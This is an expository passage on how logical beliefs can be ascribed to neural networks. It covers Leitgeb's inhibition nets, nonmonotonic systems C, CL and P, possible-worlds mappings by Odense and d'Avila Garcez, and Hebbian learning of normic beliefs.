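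The network's belief that normal birds can fly is a disposition to move from some states to others, and the connections fix that disposition. This belief differs from the ordinary conditional "if it is a bird, it flies", which is true unless the thing is a bird that doesn't fly. The formula ¬(*b* ∧ ¬*f*) expresses the conditional, and its pattern is {*n*₂}. The conditional is only about the thing currently presented to the network. When that thing is a penguin, the conditional is false, *n*₂ is off, and the network rightly doesn't believe it. The network still believes that normal birds can fly, because it would settle on *f* if the input changed to "bird". It has the same normic belief when it has no input and all four units are off, so the belief can't consist in the activity of *n*₂ or any other unit.

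Conversely, two networks can be in the same state and differ in their normic beliefs. Suppose a copy of the penguin network lacks the connection from *n*₁ to *n*₂. In the state {*n*₁}, both networks believe that there is a bird and nothing more, but only the original will go on to conclude that it flies.

This makes it tempting to say that the connection from *n*₁ to *n*₂ is the belief that birds fly. Leitgeb rejects that and says that the whole network represents each normic belief. Removing connections one at a time bears him out fairly well, even in a network with only three of them:

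- Without the connection from *n*₁ to *n*₂, the network no longer infers from "bird" that the thing flies. It also no longer infers that the thing is not a penguin, because the pattern for ¬*p* is {*n*₂, *n*₃}.
- Without the connection from *n*₁ to *n*₃, it no longer infers wings. But it also stops inferring that penguins can't fly, because *n*₃ belongs to the pattern for ¬*f*.
- Without the inhibitory connection from *n*₄, the input "penguin" turns on every unit, and the network ends up believing that the penguin both can and can't fly.

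The last two cases are surprising if one thinks of the inhibitory connection as the belief that penguins don't fly. That connection only prevents the belief that the penguin flies, by keeping *n*₂ off. The belief that it does not fly requires *n*₃ to be active, and the signal that activates *n*₃ comes through the connection one would label "birds have wings".

An inhibition net's normic beliefs never change because its connections never change. Leitgeb suggests treating these beliefs as the results of learning, which would require networks with adjustable weights. The definition would still apply to such networks, since it uses little about a network beyond its states and how they change. *Interpreted dynamical systems and qualitative laws* (Leitgeb 2005) applies the same idea to any system whose states can be paired with formulas, including evolutionary systems, which have no units or connections.

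### A logic program for the same inference

A programmer could get the penguin inference with much less trouble. A logic program is a list of facts and rules from which a computer derives further facts, and it needs only one rule here:

*f* ← *b*, not *p*

This means "conclude that it flies if it is a bird and there is no way to derive that it is a penguin". Logicians call this use of "not" negation as failure. The program derives *f* if *b* is the only fact given, but not if *p* is given too.

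Programs and networks of this sort are closely related. According to *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (2022), a common way to put symbolic knowledge into a neural network is to make the network compute the operator that applies a program's rules, so that its stable states match what the program derives. Leitgeb gives translations in both directions. To turn an inhibition net into a program, one writes a rule for each excitatory connection and adds a "not" for each unit that can block it. The penguin network becomes:

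*n*₂ ← *n*₁, not *n*₄

*n*₃ ← *n*₁

The input units are added to the program as facts. The program derives *n*₂ and *n*₃ from the fact *n*₁, but only *n*₃ from *n*₁ and *n*₄. These results match the two closures above. Leitgeb proves that this agreement holds for every inhibition net without loops.

The rule for *n*₂ has the same form as the programmer's rule for *f*, but meaning comes in at a different level. The symbols in the programmer's rule stand for birds, penguins and flying, so the rule itself has a meaning, and someone who disagrees with it can point to it. The network's rules operate on units, but the mapping assigns formulas to activation patterns. Leitgeb doesn't interpret the connections at all and thinks it will generally be impossible to read any content into a single one.

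The example is a little too small to make this convincing by itself, because anyone looking at the diagram will read *n*₁ as "bird", *n*₂ as "flies" and *n*₄ as "penguin", which turns the rule for *n*₂ into the programmer's rule. These labels fit badly. Under Leitgeb's mapping, *n*₂ on its own is the pattern for "if it is a bird, it flies", and the removals above show that each connection serves several beliefs at once. In a network with thousands of units and heavily overlapping patterns, there would be no such labels.

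Assigning meaning to patterns lets a network represent "not" and "or" without any additions. When the program is given *b* and *p*, it fails to derive *f*, but it doesn't derive that the penguin can't fly. For that it would need another rule, with a negative conclusion. *Logical Symbolicism vs. Dynamicist Connectionism* (Günther 2014) describes a network with the same limitation. It has one unit each for bird, penguin and fly, with excitation from the bird unit to the fly unit and inhibition at least as strong from the penguin unit. The fly unit is off both for a penguin and when there is no input, and nothing in the network marks the difference. In Leitgeb's network, the pattern for ¬*f* is on for a penguin and off when there is no input. The network also doesn't need a special unit for abnormal birds, of the kind that some logical systems use to state that birds fly unless they are abnormal.

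The program is much easier to inspect and change than the network. Günther points out that we can read off the assumptions behind a conclusion in a symbolic system, whereas a network gives only the series of states that led to it. We can also add a new default to a symbolic system by putting it on the list, while the corresponding network may need to be rewired throughout. He suggests, however, that the network may be quicker at drawing the inferences it is wired for.

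Adding a unit to the penguin network can change its beliefs even before the unit is connected to anything. To represent ostriches, one would probably start by adding a fifth unit, *n*₅. The pattern for ¬*f* contains every unit outside the pattern for *f*, so it grows from {*n*₃, *n*₄} to {*n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅}. The input "penguin" still leads to {*n*₁, *n*₃, *n*₄}, which lacks *n*₅, so the network no longer believes that penguins can't fly. To restore the belief, one must either connect *n*₅ to something or stipulate that it is left out of the patterns for negations.

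## An oscillating network and the conditions for a well-defined mapping

For the penguin network, Leitgeb chose patterns for four simple sentences and used rules for "and" and "not" to derive the others. Some choices of patterns make no sense as a system of beliefs, and some networks never settle when given a pattern as input. Leitgeb therefore sets six conditions on the mapping and the network. In these conditions, ⊤ is a tautology, such as "it flies or it doesn't", and ⊥ is a contradiction.

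1. *I*(⊤) is {bias}, and *I*(⊥) is the set of all units.
2. If φ entails ψ, given what the network always believes, then *I*(φ) contains *I*(ψ).
3. *I*(φ ∧ ψ) is the union of *I*(φ) and *I*(ψ).
4. Every pattern contains the bias unit.
5. Every formula's pattern has a closure.
6. The closure of {bias} is not the set of all units.

### The conditions on patterns

A rational believer accepts a tautology whatever else it believes, so the pattern for a tautology can contain only the bias unit, the one unit sure to be active in every state. If the pattern for "it flies or it doesn't" also contained *n*₂, the network would stop believing it whenever *n*₂ was off. The condition on contradictions is closer to a convention. A contradiction entails every formula, so the entailment condition already requires its pattern to contain all the other patterns, and the first condition only adds any units that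 belong to none of them.

The entailment condition refers to what the network always believes, meaning the formulas whose pattern is {bias}. In the penguin network, "if it is a penguin, it is a bird" is one of them. Suppose φ is all a network currently believes, and it always believes "if φ then ψ". It should then also believe ψ, and since the active units are exactly those in *I*(φ), the pattern for ψ must lie inside *I*(φ). If "penguin" had the pattern {*n*₄}, "bird" had {*n*₁} and "if it is a penguin, it is a bird" still had {bias}, a network in the state {*n*₄} would believe that the thing is a penguin and that penguins are birds, but not that it is a bird. The condition also gives equivalent formulas the same pattern.

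Kraus and colleagues similarly divide what a reasoning program knows into hard constraints, such as "dogs are mammals"; soft constraints, such as "birds normally fly"; and information about the situation at hand. In an interpreted network, the hard constraints are the formulas with the pattern {bias}, the soft constraints are the normic beliefs, and the rest are factual beliefs.

Since φ ∧ ψ entails both φ and ψ, the entailment condition requires its pattern to contain both of theirs. The union rule also requires that it contain nothing more. If the pattern had an extra unit, a network could believe that something is red and believe that it is large without believing that it is red and large. That would be odd for a network with two detectors, but it seems reasonable in other cases. For example, someone can believe of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose without believing that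 they all will. Leitgeb grants that the union rule is "not as unproblematic as it may seem".

The condition on the bias unit matters even though that unit is always on. A pattern without it could never be the whole network state, so its formula could never be the total belief. Every normic belief about what follows from that formula would then hold trivially, including that normal birds are not birds. Leitgeb's general rule for "not" omits the bias unit, but the penguin example includes it.

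### The conditions on settling

The last two conditions depend on the network's connections. If *I*(φ) has no closure, the network's conclusions from φ are undefined. Networks without loops always have closures, because the input settles the units that receive no connections from other units, those settle the next layer, and so on. The penguin network has no loops.

The condition on the resting state, the closure of {bias}, prevents a more general collapse. Suppose an input *s* has a closure, and we add to *s* some units that are already on in *Cl*(*s*). That state is still stable, because the added input only holds on units that were already on. If the larger input also has a closure, it must be the same state, since a closure is the one state that the network reaches from every starting point. Leitgeb calls this property Cumulativity. Now suppose that a network with no input turns on all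 its units. Any input then consists of units that would have come on anyway, so every inference ends with all units active and the network believing a contradiction.

Cumulativity fails for Balkenius and Gärdenfors's second network because its inputs have no closure in this strict sense. With unit 1 clamped, the network stays at (1,1,0,1) if it starts there, and the same is true of (1,0,1,1).

### The network that oscillates

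Leitgeb's second example has three units and a bias unit. The bias unit excites *n*₂ and *n*₃, which also excite each other. There are four inhibitory connections:

- *n*₂ blocks the connection from the bias unit to *n*₃.
- *n*₃ blocks the connection from the bias unit to *n*₂.
- *n*₁ blocks both connections between *n*₂ and *n*₃.

While *n*₁ is off, *n*₂ always comes on, because *n*₃ excites it if *n*₃ is on and the bias unit excites it otherwise. While *n*₁ is on, only the bias unit can excite *n*₂, and only if *n*₃ is off. The same holds with *n*₂ and *n*₃ swapped.

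Suppose the input is {*n*₁} and the network starts in that state. At the first update, the bias unit turns on both *n*₂ and *n*₃. At the second update, *n*₂ and *n*₃ each block the other's excitation from the bias unit, and *n*₁ blocks the connections between them, so both turn off. The network is then back at {*n*₁}, and the cycle repeats as long as the input stays the same.

This network has two stable states, although Leitgeb offers it as a case with none. If the network starts at {*n*₁, *n*₂}, it stays there, because *n*₂ keeps *n*₃ off and nothing then blocks the bias unit's excitation of *n*₂. By symmetry, it also stays at {*n*₁, *n*₃} if it starts there. The input still has no closure, because whether the network settles, and in which state, depends on where it starts.

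The mapping uses two simple sentences, *p* and *q*. Leitgeb leaves them without a meaning, but one can read them as "the left door is open" and "the right door is open". He pairs each unit with two cases:

- *n*₁: only the left door is open, or only the right one is.
- *n*₂: both doors are open, or only the left one is.
- *n*₃: both doors are open, or only the right one is.

A unit belongs to the pattern for φ unless φ is true in both of its cases. For example, *p* is true in both of *n*₂'s cases but not in both of *n*₁'s or *n*₃'s, so the pattern for *p* is {*n*₁, *n*₃}. None of the units' cases has both doors closed, so "at least one door is open" has the pattern {bias}, and the network always believes it.

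| Input | Closure | Formulas with the input as their pattern |
|---|---|---|
| bias only | *n*₂, *n*₃ | ⊤, *p* ∨ *q* |
| *n*₁ | none | none |
| *n*₂ | *n*₂, *n*₃ | none |
| *n*₃ | *n*₂, *n*₃ | none |
| *n*₁, *n*₂ | *n*₁, *n*₂ | *q* |
| *n*₁, *n*₃ | *n*₁, *n*₃ | *p* |
| *n*₂, *n*₃ | *n*₂, *n*₃ | "exactly one door is open" |
| all | all | ⊥, *p* ∧ *q*, ¬*p*, ¬*q* |

No formula can have the pattern {*n*₁}, because a formula whose pattern leaves out both *n*₂ and *n*₃ must be true in all three cases with an open door, and its pattern then leaves out *n*₁ too. The closure condition only covers patterns that belong to formulas, so the mapping is well defined even though the network oscillates. With no input, the network concludes that exactly one door is open, but it no longer draws that conclusion if it learns that the right door is open.

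In the last row of the table, "The left door is closed" has the same pattern as a contradiction, even though it is consistent. Given that at least one door is open, it entails both that the right door is open, which has the pattern {*n*₁, *n*₂}, and that exactly one door is open, which has the pattern {*n*₂, *n*₃}. Together these patterns include all the units. The network can consistently believe either consequence but not both, so it can't consistently believe that the left door is closed.

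Leitgeb's conditions allow this because the entailment condition requires a stronger formula to have a pattern at least as large as a weaker one's, but doesn't require a larger pattern to belong to a stronger formula. Leitgeb leaves out this converse to make his proofs easier, but this network couldn't satisfy it anyway. With three possible cases there are eight formulas that differ in meaning, and three units have eight states. If formulas with different meanings had to have different patterns, every state would be assigned to a formula, including {*n*₁}.

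### Stronger rules for "or" and "not"

The six conditions constrain the patterns for "or" and "not" but do not fully determine them. Both φ and ψ entail φ ∨ ψ, so the pattern for φ ∨ ψ can contain only units that the patterns for φ and ψ share, but it may omit some of those. Since φ and ¬φ together form a contradiction, the pattern for ¬φ must contain every unit outside the pattern for φ, but it may contain others too. In the two-door mapping, the patterns for *p* and *q* share *n*₁, but the pattern for *p* ∨ *q* omits it. The pattern for ¬*p* contains all three units, although only *n*₂ lies outside the pattern for *p*.

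For some of his theorems, Leitgeb removes these freedoms by requiring the penguin network's rules, which are intersection for "or" and complement (plus the bias unit) for "not". He takes the complement only among the representing units, so a network can have auxiliary units that belong to no pattern. A fifth unit in the penguin network could be auxiliary, in which case adding it wouldn't change the belief that penguins can't fly.

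The two-door example would not work under these rules. The pattern for "at least one door is open" would be {*n*₁}, the only input without a closure. Under that input the network has two stable states, the patterns for *q* and for *p*, so from the disjunction it would come to believe one disjunct or the other, depending on where it started. Ortner and Leitgeb (2011) use a more lenient definition in *Mechanizing Induction*, on which a system concludes only what all its stable states under an input have in common. From {*n*₁} the network would then conclude just that at least one door is open. However, their theorem linking such systems to a logic again assumes exactly one stable state for each formula's pattern.

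The stronger rules also change what a unit can represent. For any representing unit *n*, call a formula true in *n*'s case if its pattern leaves *n* out. The rules for "and" and "not" then work exactly like truth tables: φ ∧ ψ is true in *n*'s case if both parts are, and ¬φ is true there if φ isn't. Each unit therefore picks out one complete description of the object, and when the unit is on, the network has ruled that description out. In the penguin network the descriptions are:

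- *n*₁: neither a bird nor a penguin, without wings and unable to fly
- *n*₂: a penguin that has wings and can't fly
- *n*₃: a penguin that has no wings and can fly
- *n*₄: a bird that has wings, can fly and isn't a penguin

The input "bird" rules out the first description. The network then rules out both penguins, which leaves the ordinary flying bird. None of the four descriptions fits an ostrich or a bat, so the network couldn't consistently believe that either was in front of it.

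The intersection and complement rules don't fit units that detect features. In the network with only the red and large detectors, the intersection rule would make "red or large" a permanent belief. The complement rule would give "not red" the pattern {large}, so a large red object would make the network believe both "red" and "not red". Leitgeb defends the two rules mainly by the theorems they make possible.

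### Logical omniscience

Some consequences for belief follow from the six conditions alone. A network believes φ ∧ ψ in a state if and only if it believes both φ and ψ, because a state contains the union of two patterns exactly when it contains each of them. If it believes φ, it also believes everything φ entails, because the patterns for the entailed formulas lie inside the pattern for φ. If it believes both φ and "if φ then ψ", it also believes ψ.

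Leitgeb mentions two principles as obviously wrong and points out that even his stronger rules don't imply them. The first is that a network that believes a disjunction must believe at least one of its parts. The two-door network at rest is a counterexample, since it believes that at least one door is open but doesn't believe of either door that it is open. The second is that a network that doesn't believe φ must believe ¬φ. The same network at rest believes neither that the left door is open nor that it is closed.

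Philosophers call an agent logically omniscient if it believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. People are not, since someone can know all the clues to a logic puzzle without knowing the answer they entail. People can also contradict themselves on one subject without believing everything else, whereas these networks believe a contradiction only when all their units are on, and then they believe every formula. The penguin network's four simple sentences yield 65,536 formulas that differ in meaning, and the network always believes 4,096 of them, even with no input.

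The network needs no update to achieve this. It does need one to infer "it flies" from "it is a bird", because another unit has to turn on. But once it believes "it flies", it also believes "it flies or it is a penguin", because the units in the smaller pattern are already on. Its logical omniscience depends on which formulas the logician pairs with which sets, and is not evidence that the network could solve the puzzle.

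One reply is that the conditions describe what a network's beliefs should ideally be like, so forgetful or confused humans are not counterexamples. Leitgeb introduces the conditions as requirements on a network that is meant to be both rational and connectionist. Ortner and Leitgeb note that the standard theory of belief revision, which deals with how agents should change their beliefs given new evidence, also assumes that an agent's beliefs include all their consequences.

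This reply is fair, but in Leitgeb's account the ideal is part of the definition. If the only plausible pattern for "red and large" in some network had an extra unit, the network would have no interpretation of this kind, rather than counting as a believer that sometimes fails to put two beliefs together. The definition therefore can't be used to ascribe a logical mistake to a network, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to assess how well a network reasons.

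### Systems C, CL and P

Normic beliefs follow weaker rules. Kraus and colleagues interpret their counterpart of φ ⇒ ψ as a willingness to jump from φ to the conclusion ψ. They group the possible rules for such jumps into systems of increasing strength, and Leitgeb matches each system with a class of networks.

| System | Rules | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| C | Reflexivity, Left Equivalence, Right Weakening, Cut, Cautious Monotony | those that meet the six conditions |
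| CL | C and Loop | those that also have no loops |
| P | CL and Or | those that also follow the stronger rules for "or" and "not" and are "antitone" |

Left Equivalence lets one replace a premise with an equivalent formula, and Right Weakening lets one replace a conclusion with anything it entails. Loop concerns circles of normic beliefs. Suppose that if Ann comes to a party, Bob normally comes; if Bob comes, Carl normally comes; and if Carl comes, Ann normally comes. Then, by Loop, if Ann comes, Carl normally comes.

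Without such a circle, chaining is not allowed. Ortner and Leitgeb give the example that someone from Munich is normally German, and a German is normally not from Munich. Chaining these would wrongly imply that someone from Munich is normally not from Munich. The rules can still give specific information priority over general information. Given that birds normally fly, penguins normally don't, and all penguins are birds, one can derive in system C that something that is both a penguin and a bird normally doesn't fly.

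Each theorem has two halves. Soundness means that the normic beliefs of every network in the class obey the rules of the system. Completeness means that for every consistent set of normic beliefs that obeys the rules, some network in the class has exactly those normic beliefs and no others. (A set is inconsistent here if it contains ⊤ ⇒ ⊥, which would mean that the network believes a contradiction at rest.)

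Soundness for C follows from the conditions. Reflexivity holds because the input stays on, and the entailment condition gives Left Equivalence and Right Weakening. If α ⇒ β holds, then the closure of *I*(α) contains *I*(β), so by the union rule the pattern for α ∧ β adds to *I*(α) only units that come on anyway. By cumulativity, α and α ∧ β then lead to the same state, which gives both Cut and Cautious Monotony.

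The Loop rule holds in networks without cycles because we can compare the final states that different inputs produce layer by layer. Suppose that each of several inputs is contained in the closure of the one before it, and the first is contained in the closure of the last. In the lowest layer, a unit is on only if the input turns it on, so each input contains only lowest-layer units that the previous input also contains. Because the first input is related to the last in the same way, all the inputs contain the same units in that layer. The next layer then receives the same signals in every case, so the same argument applies to it and to each layer above.

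### Where the penguin network breaks the rule for "or"

For P, the representing units must also be antitone, meaning that adding representing units to the input never turns on another one that was off. The penguin network fails this condition by Leitgeb's own definition, because adding *n*₁ to an empty input turns on *n*₂ and *n*₃. Leitgeb nevertheless says in passing that the network satisfies the conditions for P.

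It also breaks the rule Or. The network concludes that the thing is not a penguin whether it is given "bird" or "not a bird". Since one of these must be true, reasoning by cases should lead the network to the same conclusion without any input. But at rest only the bias unit is on, and the network does not conclude this.

The problem disappears if the bias unit, rather than *n*₁, excites *n*₂ and *n*₃, and *n*₄ blocks the connection from the bias unit to *n*₂. The inputs "bird" and "penguin" lead to the same final states as before, but the resting state is now {*n*₂, *n*₃}, the pattern for "not a penguin". No representing unit now excites another, so the network is antitone. If each unit is read in terms of what it rules out, the new network rules out the ordinary penguin from the start, unless the input has already ruled out the ordinary flying bird.

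Leitgeb's completeness proof for P builds networks in much the same way. It starts from a model in which some situations are more normal than others, and gives each situation a unit that is on when the network has ruled that situation out. The bias unit excites the unit for every situation that is less than fully normal, but auxiliary units block this excitation if the network has already ruled out all the more normal alternatives. Once the network settles, the units that are still off represent the most normal situations that fit the input, and the network believes whatever is true in all of them.

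P is an attractive system because people have reached it from very different directions. Ortner and Leitgeb report that it coincides with Ernest Adams's logic of "if", where an inference is valid if the conclusion can be made as close to certain as one likes by making the premises close enough to certain. It also coincides with the part of David Lewis's logic of counterfactuals that has no conditionals inside other conditionals. Some logicians want to add a rule called Rational Monotonicity, which says that one should give up a conclusion only when one learns something one expected to be false. The two-door network breaks this rule. At rest it doesn't expect the right door to be closed, but when it learns that the door is open, it gives up the conclusion that exactly one door is open.

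### How much the theorems establish

Smolensky proposed that the system behind human intuition has no complete and precise description at the level of concepts. Günther thinks Leitgeb refuted this by proving that every such network has a complete description in a nonmonotonic logic.

The theorems are about networks that already have a mapping, though, and the six conditions are easy to satisfy. For any network that settles at rest without turning on all its units, we can choose one complete description of an object, such as an ordinary penguin, and assign the pattern {bias} to every formula that is true of it and the set of all units to every other formula. This mapping meets all six conditions, so the network's normic beliefs obey system C. But the network then believes in every state that there is an ordinary penguin in front of it, and any input that contradicts this makes it believe a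 contradiction. Although formally complete, this description of the network leaves out nearly everything it does.

A more informative description would need patterns whose formulas match how the network uses them. Günther leaves some doubt about this, noting that Leitgeb assumes network states can be ordered by how much information they carry. In an inhibition net, one state carries more information than another if it has all the same units on, plus others. Günther says it is an open question whether the states of real networks have such an ordering.

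## Other mappings: sets of possible worlds and networks that learn

Leitgeb maps formulas to sets of units. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022), in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, map in the other direction, from each network state to a set of interpretations. An interpretation is one way the world could be, in enough detail to make every simple sentence true or false. The set contains the interpretations that the state doesn't rule out. A state with fewer interpretations in its set carries more information, so states no longer have to be ordered by which units are on.

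In the simplest version, each simple sentence has its own unit, which is on if the sentence is true and off if it is false. This removes the difficulty with "not", because an inactive unit now counts as a denial. However, a single state can't leave such a sentence undecided. At every moment, a network with a unit for "the left door is open" believes either that the door is open or that it isn't. It can be undecided only if one considers several of its states together.

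### A cycle that encodes a sentence

Odense and d'Avila Garcez look at the states that a network keeps returning to, or gets ever closer to, in the long run. They take the set of interpretations for each of these states and combine the sets, by union in some cases and intersection in others. The network encodes a group of sentences if the combined set contains exactly the interpretations that make all of them true. (Officially the combined set may be smaller, as long as it settles what follows from those sentences.)

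Their first example has two units, A and B, which can stand for "the left door is open" and "the right door is open". Each unit receives a constant input of 2, a connection from itself with weight −1 and a connection from the other unit with weight −1.5. A unit turns on if its total input is at least 0.

| State (A, B) | Input to A | Input to B | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 2 | 2 | (1,1) |
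| (0,1) | 0.5 | 1 | (1,1) |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.5 | (1,1) |
| (1,1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | (0,0) |

The network ends up alternating between (1,1) and (0,0) wherever it starts. The state (1,1) allows only interpretations in which both doors are open, and (0,0) allows only those in which both are closed. The union of these two sets contains both kinds of interpretation, so the network encodes "both doors are open or both are closed".

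Under Leitgeb's definition, a network that never settles into a stable state has no conclusion. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare the way such a network cycles between states to looking at a Necker cube, a line drawing that fits two orientations and seems to flip between them.

Taking the union keeps exactly the beliefs that all the recurring states share, since a formula is true throughout the union exactly when it is true in every possible world that any of those states allows. This is close to Ortner and Leitgeb's lenient rule, which keeps the beliefs shared by all the stable states under an input, but taking the union also covers cycles. For Leitgeb's oscillating network with *n*₁ held on, it would yield only "at least one door is open", which that network believes in every state anyway.

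It is less clear that the cycle amounts to believing that the doors match. The state alternates between representing both doors as open and representing both as closed. A person who was certain that both doors were open, and then certain that both were closed, would never be in the position of someone who knows only that they match. "The doors match" follows from every state in the cycle, but each state also specifies whether the doors are open or closed.

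The framework also lets the logician count several updates as one step. If two updates count as one, the two-unit network has two stable states and no cycle. The network encodes the same sentence either way. This supports the approach, because the length of a step depends partly on how we choose to describe the network.

Intersection suits networks whose states each describe only part of the world. In another of Odense and d'Avila Garcez's examples, two units select one of four objects, *a*, *b*, *c* or *d*, and two more show whether that object has each of two properties, which might be read as "is a bird" and "has feathers". The selecting units keep their initial values. Both property units come on if either selecting unit is on, which happens for *a*, *b* and *c* but not for *d*. Each of the four final states settles the facts about one object and leaves the other three open. The sets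 of interpretations for these states have only one interpretation in common, in which *a*, *b* and *c* are birds with feathers and *d* has neither property. The network believes this only in the sense that it would answer correctly about each object in turn.

If the operation were intersection, the two-door network would be left with the empty set, because no interpretation makes both doors open and both closed. Odense and d'Avila Garcez say that such a network has no beliefs, whereas under Leitgeb's definition a network in a contradictory state believes every formula.

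### Classifiers as sets of beliefs

d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, use the intersection method to interpret ordinary deep learning. One of their examples is a network that receives pictures of two handwritten digits and has an output unit for "the first digit is smaller than the second". For any pair of pictures, the output makes that sentence true or false. Intersecting over all possible inputs gives one interpretation that settles the question for every pair. The network's beliefs are then its whole table of inputs and outputs, including the many entries it has never computed.

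Training fits the same scheme. A picture labelled "cat" becomes the sentence "this picture shows a cat", the training set becomes a list of such sentences, and training becomes a search for a network that makes them all true. d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that logic alone can't take the network beyond the list, because sentences about some pictures entail nothing about others. Networks generalise because they tend to give similar inputs similar labels, and this similarity isn't part of the logic.

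General sentences, such as "if a picture shows a cat, it still shows a cat when the cat is moved to the left", can supply some of what is missing. Some architectures encode a sentence whatever their weights are. For instance, if the final layer selects the most active output unit, the network encodes "exactly one label applies". In other cases, researchers add a penalty during training for outputs that violate the sentence, and the trained network may satisfy the sentence only approximately.

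d'Avila Garcez and Odense therefore define fidelity, a score from 0 to 1 that reaches 1 only if the network satisfies the sentences completely. Suppose three output units have the values 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, and one treats these as independent probabilities that three labels apply. The fidelity to "the first two labels apply and the third doesn't" is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192.

D'Avila Garcez and Odense also calculate when background knowledge should help. Many interpretations fit the training data, and training arrives at each with some probability. They assume that adding a true sentence removes the interpretations that violate it and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. If training without the sentence would satisfy it only a quarter of the time, adding it makes the correct interpretation four times as likely. If training also favours simple interpretations, the most useful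 sentences exclude interpretations that are simple but wrong. They acknowledge that their assumption may fail, because an added sentence can change the course of training in unpredictable ways and may even make the correct interpretation less likely.

This way of ascribing beliefs always gives a classifier with on/off outputs a complete and consistent set of beliefs, however badly the classifier performs. Suppose the digit network classifies picture 1 as smaller than picture 2, and picture 2 as smaller than picture 3, but not picture 1 as smaller than picture 3. "Smaller than" is then not transitive in the network's interpretation, so the network counts as believing that it is not transitive. It would be more natural to say that the network misread a picture. Like Leitgeb's conditions, the definition rules out inconsistency between beliefs.

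Other work co-authored by d'Avila Garcez extends the logic to current architectures. *From Neural Networks to Logical Theories*, by El Harzli and colleagues, matches combined modal logics, the logics of "necessarily" and "possibly", with networks that set one another's weights. It uses the match to derive results about which logical properties graph neural networks and transformer encoders can express. These results concern what an architecture can compute, and we would still need a mapping to say what a particular state means.

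### Units that stand for ruled-out possibilities

Leitgeb's completeness proofs contain a possible-worlds mapping of their own. In the networks that Leitgeb builds there, each situation has a unit, which is on when the network has ruled that situation out. The pattern for a formula is

*I*(φ) = {bias} ∪ {the units for all situations in which φ is not true}.

The network therefore believes φ when φ is true in every situation it has not ruled out. This is the usual account of belief in possible-worlds semantics. For a single state, it also agrees with Odense and d'Avila Garcez's approach if one maps each state to the situations whose units are off.

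Leitgeb's rules look less strange on this reading. The pattern for φ ∧ ψ is a union because φ ∧ ψ is false in every world where either part is false. A tautology is not false in any world, so its pattern contains only the bias unit. Believing a contradiction means ruling out every possible world, since a contradiction is false in all of them.

A small network built by Leitgeb's recipe has one unit for each of four situations: the object is a stone, a flying bird other than a penguin, an ostrich or a penguin. The stone is the most normal, the flying bird comes next, and the ostrich and the penguin are equally abnormal. For each situation except the stone, the bias unit turns on that situation's unit unless the network has ruled out every more normal situation.

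| Input | Units the input holds on | Situations left open | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | stone | not a bird |
| "bird" | stone | flying bird | it flies |
| "bird that can't fly" | stone, flying bird | ostrich, penguin | it is one or the other |
| "penguin" | stone, flying bird, ostrich | penguin | it can't fly |

Given "bird", the input turns on the stone's unit, which blocks the excitation of the flying bird's unit. Because the flying bird's unit stays off, the bias unit keeps the ostrich's and the penguin's units on, which excludes both exceptions. If the input then adds that the bird can't fly, the flying bird's unit comes on and the other two turn off. This rules out the flying bird and makes the ostrich and the penguin possible again, so the network no longer supports the conclusion that the bird can fly.

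In the "bird that can't fly" case, the network believes that the object is an ostrich or a penguin without believing either. Unlike the original penguin network, it can also believe that an ostrich is in front of it.

These gains require more units. Twenty simple sentences allow more than a million complete descriptions of an object, and a network that treated each description as a separate possibility would need a unit for each. Propositions have a distributed representation here, since each pattern covers many units and each unit belongs to many patterns. But each whole situation has a local representation, a single labelled unit rather like a grandmother neuron. Leitgeb's proof for the weaker system C relaxes this a little, because a unit can stand for an incomplete description, as the units of the two-door network do. In either case, the proof shows that a network with the required beliefs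 exists but gives no reason to expect training to produce units of this kind.

### What Hebbian learning does to beliefs

Normic beliefs depend on a network's connections, so a network that learns can gain and lose them. Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2024), in *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, analyse this for Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between two units that are active together. Their networks have weighted connections, on/off units and no cycles. To learn from a pattern *S*, the network first settles with *S* as its input. The weight of each connection from a unit *m* to a unit *n* then changes as follows:

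- If *m* and *n* are both on in the settled state, the weight increases by η, the learning rate.
- Otherwise, the weight stays the same.

Schultz Kisby and colleagues repeat this until it no longer changes how the network responds to any input. In *Reduction Axioms for Iterated Hebbian Learning* (2024), they give the example of a network that believes birds fly and penguins don't. The network repeatedly observes puffins, which share many features with penguins, and comes to believe that penguins fly.

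A network with four units shows how this can happen. Units for "bird", "black and white" and "penguin" connect to a unit for "flies" with weights 1, 0 and −3. η is 1, and the "flies" unit turns on if its total input is at least 1. A puffin activates "bird" and "black and white", and a penguin activates all three input units.

| Puffins seen | Weight from "bird" | Weight from "black and white" | Total input to "flies" for a penguin |
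|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

After two puffins, the network infers that a penguin flies, although it has seen no penguins in the meantime and the inhibitory weight hasn't changed. A single puffin is enough to make it infer that a zebra flies, because "black and white" alone now supplies an input of 1. From the fourth puffin on, the network's responses no longer change. Schultz Kisby and colleagues have a formula for a number of repetitions that is always sufficient, which gives thirteen for this network.

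Their main theorem makes it possible to predict the trained network's responses without training it. Write Prop(*B*) for the state in which the network settles on input *B*, and Reach(*B*) for all the units that one can get to from *B* along connections, whatever their weights. After the network has fully learned *A*, its response to *B* is

Prop(*B* ∪ (Prop(*A*) ∩ Reach(Prop(*A*) ∩ Prop(*B*)))),

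where Prop refers to the untrained network. In the example, *A* is the puffin pattern and *B* the penguin pattern.

1. The settled states for *A* and *B* have "bird" and "black and white" in common.
2. From those two units one can reach "flies", which is also part of the settled state for *A*.
3. Adding "flies" to the penguin input and running the old network gives a state with all four units on.

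If the settled states for *A* and *B* have no unit in common, learning *A* does not affect the response to *B*. If they share units, learning *A* can remove conclusions as well as add them, because a newly active unit may inhibit others.

### The completeness result and its assumptions

To turn the theorem into a logic, Schultz Kisby and colleagues write [φ]ψ for "after the network learns φ, ψ holds". They also use T, based on Prop, for what is typically the case, and K, based on Reach, for what the network knows. Reduction axioms move [φ] further inside a formula until it disappears. For example, "after learning φ, ψ and χ hold" becomes "after learning φ, ψ holds, and after learning φ, χ holds". Every statement about the trained network therefore has an equivalent statement about the untrained one.

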